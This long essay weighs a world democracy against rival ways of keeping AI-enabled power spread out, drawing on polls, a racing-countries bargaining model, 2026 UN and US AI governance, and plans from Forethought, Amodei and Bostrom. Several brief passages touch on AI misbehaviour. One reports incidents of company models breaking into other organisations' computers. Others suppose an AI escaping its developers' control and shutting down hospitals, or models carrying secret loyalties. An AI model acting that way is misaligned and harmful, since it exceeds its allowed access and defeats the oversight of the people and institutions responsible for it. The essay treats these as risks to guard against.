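Scholars often dismiss world government because they assume hardly anyone wants it. Ghassim and Pauli tested this assumption between 2017 and 2021 by asking more than 42,000 people in 17 countries whether they would support one. They showed each person a randomly chosen version of the proposal, so any large difference in support between the groups must have come from the wording.

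The shortest version proposed only "the establishment of a world government". A democratic version added free and fair elections or other ways for people worldwide to take part. A limited version gave the world government the right and power to deal with issues like climate change, poverty and peace, and left everything else to national governments. The fullest version included all of these details.

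| Version | Support, counting countries equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited | 69% | 72% |

Either detail alone raised support by nearly 20 points when countries counted equally, but both together raised it little more than one did. People may simply want some reassurance that the proposal isn't for an empire.

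The United States was the only country without a majority for the fullest version. It was supported by 45% of Americans, and 30% supported a world government when the question gave no details. Almost a third of the American sample didn't answer, while in most countries nearly everyone did. Support was generally lower in powerful countries, perhaps because people there expected to lose influence. China was an exception, with about 71% in favour, though only 6% strongly so.

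A newer poll found much less enthusiasm. In September 2025 the polling firm Nira Data asked 117,071 people in 101 countries whether they would support "a citizen-elected World Parliament to handle global issues". According to Democracy Without Borders' *Global Public Opinion on a World Parliament* (2026), 40% were in favour, 27% were against and 33% were neutral. The organisation commissioned the poll and campaigns for such a parliament, so it had an interest in the result. But it published the figures for every country, including the 16, all democracies, where opponents outnumbered supporters. In the United States 27% were in favour and 35% against, compared with 37% and 28% in China.

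The two surveys probably differ largely because Ghassim and Pauli deliberately left out a neutral option. Excluding neutral answers, 60% of people in the 2025 poll were in favour, including 57% in China and 43% in the United States, which is close to Ghassim and Pauli's American figure of 45%. Democracy Without Borders hopes that neutral people would support the idea if they heard more about it. Some might, but many supporters in the earlier survey were also lukewarm. Of the 69% who favoured the fullest version, 28 percentage points came from people who only "somewhat" supported it.

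Neither survey mentioned what a world democracy would need in order to restrain a powerful group, such as taxes, weapons inspectors and an army. People also answered without hearing from opponents. In early 2005, polls in France showed around 60% support for a proposed European constitution, but in May, after a few months of campaigning, 55% voted against it. Opponents of a world parliament would have plenty of money for a campaign, since people with above-average incomes were the most opposed group in the 2025 poll, with 48% against and 29% in favour.

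The surveys are good evidence that most people outside the United States don't reject the idea outright. But few people have thought about it, and American voters, whose government would have to give up the most, are among the least willing.

### What the leaders would have to give up

Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can block an amendment to the UN Charter. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, so 34 senators can always defeat one. The 17 least populous states, with about 7% of Americans, elect 34 senators. Letting a world parliament tax Americans or command troops in the United States would probably also require a constitutional amendment, which any 13 states could block.

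Founding a world democracy without the United States would avoid these obstacles but leave out most of the world's AI computing power. To join, the United States would have to give up its lead in return for a little over 4% of the votes in a parliament with seats allocated by population.

A simple model shows when a leading country might accept equality. Suppose two countries are racing to dominate the world with AI. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and sharing control equally is worth 50 to each. Racing also costs each country c, which covers the expense and the risk of a disaster. A country with a probability p of winning should prefer to share if

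100p − c < 50

If c is 10, a country should agree to share if its chance of winning is below 60%. Both countries will therefore agree only if each has between a 40% and a 60% chance. If c is 30, perhaps because both fear losing control of their AI systems, they will agree as long as each has between a 20% and an 80% chance. Uncertainty about who will win and fear of the race itself both make agreement easier. Overconfidence makes it harder, because if c is 10 and each country believes it has a 65% chance, both will refuse, even though their actual chances can't add up to more than 100%.

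Suppose the total at stake is 100 and each side loses 10 by racing (c = 10). A leader with an 80% chance of winning would still reject equal shares, because it expects 70 from racing. It might accept a deal that gave it 75 and left 25 for its rival, which expects only 10 from racing. So there is often some bargain that both would accept, but the stronger side will insist on more than an equal share.

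The great powers insisted on a veto as a condition of creating the United Nations. When smaller countries objected at the founding conference in San Francisco in 1945, Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show that rejecting the veto would mean losing the Charter. They gave in, and the US Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. An egalitarian world democracy would have to win over these powers without offering them a veto.

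The model treats a country as one person, but the people who negotiate for it have their own interests. China's leaders would have to allow free elections, at least to choose the country's delegates, and could lose power at home as a result. A world democracy might be worse for them than losing the race, whatever the Chinese public thinks.

AI companies would also resist some of the terms, and governments depend on the companies' knowledge. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points out that private firms make many of the most important decisions about advanced AI, including what to build and when to release it. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN members committed to making their technology laws comply with international law but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. Governments could have gone further, because they can still regulate markets and cut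 off the supply of chips. But a government that hopes its own companies will win the AI race has little reason to use those powers on behalf of foreigners.

### When strong countries have accepted limits

Strong countries have sometimes accepted limits on themselves when they didn't know who would be ahead. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that barred countries from claiming territory on the Moon or placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The first crewed Moon landing was still two years away, and either country might have got there first. They gave up little by signing, though, and the treaty created no authority to enforce its rules.

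Fear of an equal rival has also led governments to agree to limits. In 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range weapons, the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited their defences against missiles. Each feared an expensive race that neither could win. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when Russia was much weaker. An agreement that rests on equality between rivals may therefore end when one pulls ahead, which could happen quickly with AI.

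War made agreement possible in Western Europe. In 1951 France, West Germany and four smaller countries agreed to place their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which was the beginning of the European Union. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, wanted to make another war between France and Germany "materially impossible" (Jebari and Adler, 2025, *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*). France gained some control over German industry, and West Germany gained equal treatment and an end to the controls the victors had imposed on it. Britain, then Western Europe's largest producer of both coal and steel, stayed out and joined 21 years later, when its economy had fallen behind.

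Strong countries also accept common rules when they can't get what they want alone. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) recommends aviation as a model for AI, because governments agreed in 1944 to create a UN agency for it and flying later became very safe. But airlines need permission to land in other countries, so even the United States had to cooperate. American AI companies depend on foreigners mainly for customers and for the equipment that makes their chips. The countries that supply this equipment have real bargaining power, at least until the United States can make its own.

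The record on weapons agreements is discouraging. Chesterman notes that the countries most able to use autonomous weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments in talks about them. The Baruch Plan failed partly because American officials expected their monopoly on the bomb to last for years. The United States has also resisted an agreement on tax, winning an exemption from parts of the global minimum tax in January 2026 by threatening to retaliate.

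The United States is in a similar position with AI. Its companies have most of the computing power and the best public models, so its leaders probably think their chance of winning is well above 60%. In September 2026, President Trump described AI as a contest with a winner and a loser and "probably" no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. A leader who believes this will think that accepting equality means losing.

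### Where talks on AI stood in late 2026

The United Nations has two bodies for AI, and neither can make rules. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which the General Assembly appointed on February 12, 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, while China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The American representative said her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, according to AP (2026). She added that the United States would work with "like-minded nations" instead.

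The UN scientific panel's preliminary report, published on July 1, warned that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said AI was advancing faster than governments could adapt, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

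The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held its first session in Geneva a few days later. IT-Online reported that Rein Tammsaar, one of its chairs, hoped it would start "AI's San Francisco moment". But it was a forum for discussion and had no treaty to sign. By November its new chairs were planning a second session, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

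Support for the UN's work on AI became more divided during the year. In late November a General Assembly committee considered a draft resolution that affirmed the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. Russia wrote the draft, which backed the panel and the Dialogue, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The committee approved it by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). European governments had welcomed the panel nine months earlier. If countries can't agree on a resolution that requires no sacrifice from them, they are a long way from agreeing on a world parliament with an army.

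Smaller groups of rich countries have done more, but they leave most people out. In 2024 the UN estimated that only the seven G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while more than a hundred countries had joined none. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) adds that poorer countries often have to adapt to rules that rich countries wrote for themselves.

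The United States prefers voluntary promises from its own companies. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). Each company promised to monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put independent board members in charge of fixing any problems. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by December 31.

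Nobody outside the United States had a say in the accord, which followed several incidents where the companies' models got into other organisations' computers. Good auditors could make such accidents less likely, but they would do little to prevent concentrated power. The accord has no penalties and doesn't settle who chooses the auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). An auditor hired by a company might hesitate to expose its chief executive. According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn the promises into law one day, but Trump called them "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

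Talks between the United States and China may matter more than the UN's work, because those two governments could do the most to slow the race. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Two months later in Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

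A deal between the two could reduce the danger of war or an accident, but it might also protect their joint lead. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while other members promised never to acquire any. The five also promised to work towards disarmament, but more than fifty years later all of them still have nuclear weapons. A similar treaty on AI could leave two governments with most of the world's power, even if they promised to give it up.

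### How fast institutions and AI have moved

The table shows how long some international institutions and rules took to create.

| Institution or rule | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | great powers' draft, 1944 | in force, 1945 | 1 year |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | agreement, 1987 | 2 years |
| EU AI Act | proposal, 2021 | adoption, 2024 | 3 years |
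| International Criminal Court | draft by UN lawyers, 1994 | court founded, 2002 | 8 years |
| Elected European Parliament | appointed assembly, 1952 | first direct elections, 1979 | 27 years |
| UN Parliamentary Assembly | campaign launched, 2007 | none yet | 19 years so far |

Some of these institutions took longer to create than their starting dates suggest. The international criminal court took 54 years if counted from 1948, when the General Assembly first asked for a study of one. The court still has no authority over much of the world's military power, because the United States, China and Russia never joined. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on several of its judges.

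The European Parliament is the closest precedent for what campaigners for a world parliament want, and its history is discouraging. The six founding governments were democracies with similar economies and a common fear of the Soviet Union. They agreed in 1957 that voters should elect the assembly directly, but took 22 years to arrange it. The elected Parliament gained the power to block laws in some policy areas 14 years after that, and later treaties extended this power to most European laws.

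The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can move quickly when the most powerful ones have little to lose. Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. But it restricted only certain chemicals, and the American company DuPont, their largest producer, was already developing substitutes to sell.

AI companies work to much shorter timetables. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. When it gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they could complete about 23% without help in March 2026 and about 46% by October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In those seven months the UN's scientific panel held its first meeting and wrote a preliminary report.

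*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and human experts chose which experiments to run in AI research. The model got 2.3 times as much out of the same computing power as the best expert attempt, and this advantage had been doubling about every three months.

OpenAI could miss its target, and a would-be ruler would still need robots and factories, or an existing army. So the deadline for creating a world democracy may be ten or twenty years away instead of two. But the European assembly took more than twenty years to hold its first direct elections.

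Theories of how a world government might arise usually allow much more time. Jebari and Adler review several of them and conclude that some system for settling disputes between countries will probably emerge within a few centuries. One reason is that trade has grown from about a quarter of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022, which gives governments more incentive to create common institutions. But the system they predict could be a union of independent countries, which might not be strong enough to restrain a dominant AI company, and it need not be democratic.

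The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that a world state is inevitable, perhaps within about 200 years. He thinks that people want others to recognise them as equals, and that those who are denied this will keep fighting for it. Suppressing them takes a lot of resources, and respect from people one considers inferior means little. In his view, only a world state that guarantees equal recognition to everyone would be stable. But if machines make it much easier to suppress people, one of the main pressures toward a world state in his theory disappears. His forecast therefore depends on people keeping the bargaining power that, under premise 1, they could lose.

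A rough calculation shows how much the deadline matters. Suppose that each year there is a small chance, a, that people found an effective world democracy, and a small chance, b, that power becomes permanently concentrated. If both chances stay constant, the probability that the world democracy comes first is about

a / (a + b)

Wendt's estimate of 200 years would correspond to a yearly chance of about 0.5% that a world democracy is founded. If permanent concentration has a 2% chance each year, the world democracy comes first about 20% of the time. If concentration has a 5% chance, this falls to 9%. The odds would be even only if the two yearly chances were equal. Nobody knows the true numbers, and neither chance is likely to stay constant. A campaign could raise the chance of a world democracy, and slowing AI development would also help by lowering the chance of concentration.

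### What a crisis could change

Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions need a crisis. The First World War led to the League of Nations and the Second to the United Nations. A disaster involving AI might persuade governments to accept limits they reject today. In the model of the two racing countries, such a disaster would make racing less attractive, so even a country with a large lead might prefer to share control.

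The disaster would have to frighten whoever governs the leading country, though. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and shut down hospitals in several countries, the US government might want inspections everywhere, including at home. If an American general used robot soldiers to take over the government, other countries would be just as alarmed, but they would need the general's consent.

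Crises don't always bring governments together. The Covid-19 pandemic killed millions of people, but countries took until May 2025 to adopt a treaty on preparing for the next one. By then the United States had announced that it was leaving the World Health Organization. The pandemic doesn't seem to have made people keener on world government either. In 2021 Ghassim and Pauli asked some people in ten countries, not including the United States or Russia, about a democratic world government that would deal with issues like the pandemic, and 72% were in favour. Support for the general version, which didn't mention the pandemic, averaged about 74% in those ten countries and 69% across the whole survey.

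A crisis can also concentrate power faster than it creates new checks on it. The United States greatly expanded its government's surveillance powers within 45 days of the September 11, 2001 attacks. A president already has an army, a police force and emergency laws, while a world parliament would have to start from nothing. If a crisis made a world democracy and a permanent concentration of power each ten times as likely in a given year, the odds of the democracy coming first would not improve, and people would have much less time to prepare.

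Some supporters of world government have been willing to use force. In the late 1940s the British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic weapons. James Burnham, an American writer, argued in 1947 that the bomb would either destroy civilisation or lead to a world empire with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. The United States might have been able to try this while it alone had the bomb. But a war could have killed millions, and the winner would have held the kind of power that a world democracy is supposed to prevent.

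Rousseau warned that founding a federation by revolution could do more harm than good, and his warning still matters. A coalition that tried to force the United States or China into a world democracy would risk nuclear war. Even the threat of force could make a leading country race harder, hoping to become too strong to challenge.

Peaceful campaigning does little harm if it fails, so Rousseau's warning doesn't apply to it. Campaigners can also prepare for a crisis without wanting one. American officials were planning for a new international organisation by 1942, three years before the war ended, so the governments at San Francisco had a draft to argue over. After a disaster, the strongest governments might be willing to agree for only a few months, so a detailed plan for inspecting data centres or electing a world assembly could be useful even if it was written while they refused to discuss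 it.

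## Other ways to keep power spread

A world democracy can't restrain anyone until governments adopt it. People worried about concentrated power could try other remedies sooner, but premise 6 is that none would work as well. Four have serious support: democracies could jointly control the most advanced AI, rival powers could hold each other back, each country could strengthen its own checks on power, or many people could share ownership of AI.

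### A coalition of democracies

Forethought argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a world government in effect, even if nobody planned it. Someone has to decide whose instructions take priority when the AGI receives conflicting ones, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. The board would then control the AGI and every later system it helped to build. If progress became fast enough, those systems might soon run most of the economy, raise an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. It would then be up to the board whether to hand power back to others.

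This could happen only if developers learn to make AI reliably follow instructions and the project can get far ahead before anyone stops it. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to succeed, because its own government could take it over. No higher authority could take over a government's project, but other countries could threaten war or cut off its supply of chipmaking equipment.

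Forethought therefore wants several democratic governments to run the project jointly, so that if one became authoritarian the others could resist. It gives three reasons for not including every country. The United States would probably reject a global democracy and might go ahead alone, voters worldwide may be more open to strong leaders, and the gain from including everyone would be fairly small. Going from a single ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten.

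Counting in factors of ten makes some sense if the aim is to include a variety of moral views, as Forethought intends, because the second hundred million people probably hold much the same views as the first. But by this measure, a ruling committee of 10,000 would be halfway between a dictator and a hundred million voters. China could reach the level of a hundred million voters if the Communist Party let its members, who number about 100 million, choose the country's leaders, even though 1.3 billion other Chinese people would still have no say.

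People also need votes to protect their own interests, and each additional person left out matters as much as the one before. The nine founding countries in Forethought's plan have about 760 million people, so a coalition of only these countries would exclude nearly ten times as many people as it includes. Forethought's argument shows that a coalition would be much better than a dictator, but not that it would be nearly as good as a world democracy.

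The model for the coalition is Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites. It began quickly, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The US Congress called for such a system in August 1962, and two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement. American officials had avoided negotiating through the UN, where they expected delays and demands for one vote per country.

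Votes in Intelsat depended on how much each country used the system. The United States started with 60.1% and could not fall below 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decisions required another 12.5%, so it needed some European support. The interim agreement required members to negotiate a permanent one, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%.

A leading country therefore gave up its majority after nine years, as it had expected to. This is the best evidence for an interim charter. However, everyone involved had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and the United States needed other countries to host ground stations. Satellites also gave it no way to overpower its partners. A country with a growing lead in AI would have much less reason to keep a promise to give up its majority.

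Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block one.

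Votes would stay fixed because AGI might let a country grow its population very quickly, perhaps by creating digital citizens. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but every founding government could shut them down remotely. Each would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could use the model unless six founders agreed. Countries outside the project that stopped training advanced models would get a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

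Members would have to agree on a permanent charter within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Five years is probably too long. If AI made research ten times as fast, those five years would bring as much progress as fifty years did before, and whoever controlled the data centres might no longer need anyone else's agreement. Settling the charter before AGI exists would be safer, although Forethought wants to wait, partly so that AGI can help design it.

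The plan also conflicts with the advice in Forethought's own report on coups that governments should avoid merging AI projects unless merging is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project is easier to inspect than five competing ones, but anyone who captured it would gain more power. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and calls its membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

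Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to keep their lead in AI without merging their projects. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines AI equivalent to a country of 100 million geniuses, with ten million designing weapons and another ten million planning strategy. A country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. He also wants them to make joining them so attractive that other countries accept their standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression. Anthropic has argued that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

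Amodei's coalition would protect its members against China better than against the United States. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so if an American president began using AI for repression, the others could only expel the country with most of the computing power. In *How Democracy Survives*, a 2023 collection edited by Holm and Deese, the philosopher John Davenport describes a stronger league with an elected legislature and its own armed forces, but admits that governments aren't ready for one. He also suggests an alliance that could impose joint sanctions by a large majority vote and compensate the members who lost most from them, much as unions pay striking workers. Such compensation might have helped other countries stand up to the United States over the global minimum tax.

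Critics outside the coalition object that it would make rules for people who had no part in writing them. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, points out that a biological weapon made with AI would spread beyond the coalition's borders, and that poor countries with weak health systems might suffer most. In Amodei's essay, developing countries appear only as recipients of benefits. Ryan adds that inspectors need to go where the dangers are, including countries the members distrust, and proposes starting UN talks on inspections now. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) calls an international effort without China incoherent.

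Yao Xu and Guo Borui are more suspicious of Amodei's motives. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), they argue that compulsory testing would burden small companies and universities more than Anthropic, which already does much of it. Testing could still be good policy even if it helps Anthropic. But they also point out that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only for domestic use, so the ban wouldn't protect foreigners from the coalition's drones.

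China could also respond by racing harder. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the democracies-first strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American interests. A coalition trying to stay a year ahead would find it hard to pause for six months if its systems started behaving strangely.

### A balance among several powers

Rival powers can keep each other in check without agreeing on anything. Suppose three powers have strengths of 40, 35 and 25. The strongest can't safely attack either of the others, because the two weaker powers have a combined strength of 60. At its best, such a balance gives small countries a choice of protectors and leaves dissidents somewhere to flee.

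AI could upset the balance quickly. If the leader's strength started at 40 and doubled every year, while the others' combined strength started at 60 and grew by half, the leader would have 80 against their 90 after one year, and 160 against 135 after two. The weaker powers would have to act within about 17 months, probably before they were sure that they needed to.

Nuclear weapons might protect them for longer, since even a much weaker country can threaten terrible retaliation. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, doubts that this would be enough. Powerful AI might find hidden submarines, attack the satellites that detect missile launches, or manipulate the people who operate the weapons. It might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when retaliation would make sense. Nobody knows whether any of this is possible, but a leader who believed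 it was might risk trying it.

A balance of power between countries can also make a coup at home more likely. In Forethought's scenario, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a foreign rival. Governments that fear falling behind will be tempted to skip safeguards, including those that protect them from their own commanders.

Even a stable balance of power protects states more reliably than it protects people. Amodei warns that the world could divide into repressive blocs, each strong enough to resist the others and to crush opposition at home. Rival powers can also collude at the expense of weaker ones. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland, which no longer existed as a state by 1795. The United States and China could similarly agree to deny advanced AI to everyone else.

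More independent powers would make such a deal harder. The policy researcher Anton Leicht told 80,000 Hours that middle powers should secure a place in supply chains that advanced AI will depend on. Europe, Japan and South Korea could make the medicines that AI invents, for example, or supply parts for robots. This would give them something to withhold, though only until the leading powers could make it themselves.

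Supporters of a balance and supporters of a democratic lead want nearly opposite policies on chip exports. Selling chips to China would keep the two sides more equal, but it would also help a government that already uses AI against its own people. Export controls make more sense if the main danger is an autocracy taking the lead than if it is anyone getting too far ahead.

### Checks inside countries

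A country can act on its own to make it harder for one person to seize power with AI. Forethought recommends that developers train their systems to refuse to help with coups or with inserting secret loyalties into other systems. Outside auditors should examine the models, the data and the code used to train them. Security for all three should also guard against the developer's own senior executives.

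Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose each of three suppliers independently has a 10% chance of secretly working for a plotter. The chance that at least one does is 27%, compared with 10% for a single supplier, but the chance that all three do is 0.1%. Using several suppliers therefore makes some betrayal more likely, but the army will probably still have uncompromised AI to resist it with. This helps only if no single commander controls all the AI systems, and Forethought would bar any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup.

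Other branches of government need advanced AI too. A court or parliament without it might not understand what a president's systems were doing. Amodei proposes that anyone facing a lawsuit or penalty from the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. Judges or a legal panel might also be able to switch off autonomous weapons. Legislators have been kept uninformed before. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, and that Harry Truman, then vice-president, didn't learn of it until Franklin Roosevelt died.

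Powerful people have a selfish reason to accept such limits. A general, a president and a chief executive might each like to rule alone, but none can be sure of winning, and each could lose everything if another won. They are most likely to agree to limits before it becomes clear who would win.

American states have begun passing laws on the most advanced AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on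 Frontier AI* (2026).

Legislators wrote these laws mainly to prevent disasters such as attacks with biological weapons, and a company could probably comply without checking whether its models were secretly loyal to its chief executive. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Still, auditors already inside a company could look for hidden loyalties if a later law required it. California's protection for whistleblowers may be more useful at first, as long as companies still employ people who would notice something wrong.

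National checks have two serious weaknesses. Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power, and a state law can do little about a president who commands the army. National checks also protect only the citizens of countries that have them. An American government could obey every court at home and still use a huge lead in AI to dominate other countries, perhaps with its own voters' approval.

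### Wide ownership

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes letting people worldwide buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. Governments would still regulate the companies but would promise not to seize them or force foreigners to sell. Investors from any one country might be able to own up to 20%. Bostrom hopes that rich and powerful people in rival countries would then have something to lose from sabotage or war. The arrangement needs no new world institution, and some of the companies already sell shares to the public.

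Bostrom argues that this would be more equal than an American government project. Americans are 4.2% of the world's people. If they shared control of AGI equally and nobody else had any, the Gini coefficient of inequality would be

1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

Bostrom estimates the figure for share ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

The Gini coefficient is a poor guide to who can be stopped, though the point about how many people would benefit is fair. If all Americans had equal votes, it would take about 170 million of them to form a majority. The richest 1% of adults own almost half the world's wealth, so if votes were allocated in proportion to wealth, perhaps 60 million people could outvote everyone else in the world. In practice, far fewer could form a majority. Bostrom notes that three investment firms cast about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest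 listed companies.

Different classes of shares could concentrate control much further. Bostrom's example includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000. Someone whose special shares made up just over 0.1% of such a company could outvote the owners of all the ordinary shares. Bostrom would like the special shares to be widely held too, but founders often want to keep control. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its seven co-founders hold, through another company, a single share that will carry 50.1% of the vote on most matters, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). A separate trust elects most of the board. Public shareholders will get part of the profits but almost no control.

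Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them. An alternative is to give everyone an equal stake. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed taxing large American companies in shares and distributing the proceeds to all adult citizens, and in 2024 he suggested giving everyone a slice of computing power to use, sell or donate.

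Equal stakes don't stay equal if people can sell them. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for a few dollars because they needed the money or didn't know what the vouchers were worth, and by the end of the decade a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. A rule against selling would prevent this, but someone would still have to vote on behalf of billions of small shareholders, and that person would be a target for bribery.

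Giving everyone a share of computing power would raise the same problem of control. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, each person could use one for about three and a half minutes a day. Millions of people who pooled their time could run a powerful system of their own, perhaps to check what a government's AI was doing. But the chips would still be in a few companies' data centres, and whoever guarded the buildings could cut everyone off. Similarly, foreign shareholders would keep their shares but lose access to the models if a government did what the United States did in June 2026.

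Ownership therefore depends on courts to enforce it. It could give people an income that doesn't depend on their work, which would make it easier for them to oppose their rulers, but it can't replace the institutions that stop a ruler from taking that income.

### How they compare

| Arrangement | Who is represented | What it can enforce | What happens if it fails | How soon it could exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
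| Coalition of democracies | Voters in member countries, about 9% of humanity in Forethought's plan | Limits on members' AI and a ban on selling chips to outsiders | Its strongest member could dominate everyone | A few years, if the United States wants it |
| Balance of powers | Governments, whether or not their people chose them | Nothing directly, though each power can resist the others | War, or rule by the winner | Partly exists now |
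| Checks inside countries | Citizens of those countries | Court orders, audits and limits on command | One country falls to a small group, which could then threaten others | Months to a few years |
| Wide ownership | Shareholders in proportion to their votes, or everyone if stakes are equal | Decisions within a company, as far as governments allow | Founders or a government take control | Now for shares, years for equal stakes |
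| World democracy | Everyone who can vote freely | Taxes, inspections and disarmament, if it has the powers | A tyranny with no outside opponents | Probably decades |

Only a world democracy would give a Nigerian or an Indonesian an equal vote on what American and Chinese AI companies may do. Premise 6 is therefore true if the aim is to stop powerful countries from dominating foreigners. It is much weaker if the aim is to stop a few people from seizing power in the next ten years, because a world democracy probably won't exist in that time and some of the alternatives could.

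The alternatives can also make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Audits and courts could make a coup in the United States less likely, but foreign auditors can't inspect a Chinese laboratory without China's consent, so other countries would still need enough strength to resist if China's rulers pulled ahead. Allies that supply essential equipment could restrain an American president if the courts had failed to.

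### Steps towards a world democracy, and obstacles to it

In 1939, Clarence Streit proposed that about fifteen democracies form a union that might grow to include the world. A coalition on AI could grow the same way if it admitted any country that met published standards and gave new members real votes. The European Union grew from six members to 28 before Britain left.

But early members may prefer to keep their advantages. The winners of the Second World War still have their vetoes on the Security Council more than eighty years later. If an interim AI charter stays in force until its members replace it, a country with 52% of the votes can keep its majority by refusing every alternative. The founders could agree at the start that the largest share of votes will shrink each year, or that the project's chips will stop working unless a new charter is in place by the deadline. Either rule would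 give the leading country a reason to negotiate.

A balance of power keeps a world democracy possible by preventing anyone from ruling the world first. Governments are also more willing to share control when they are unsure who would win a race. But a long race would make them less willing to let in each other's inspectors, and the two strongest governments could make a private deal that shuts out everyone else.

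Better national checks on power would rarely hinder a world democracy. A world authority would need experienced auditors, tests for hidden loyalties and weapons designed to comply with court orders, and countries could develop all of these at home first. A president who has to obey judges is also more likely to keep a treaty.

Bostrom's proposal would use laws, treaties and data centres in several countries to make an AGI company as hard as possible for any government to seize. Those protections might save the company from a dictator, but they would also help it resist a world parliament that had voted to break it up. Governments that want to keep the power to break up such a company should promise its investors fair compensation rather than permanent control.
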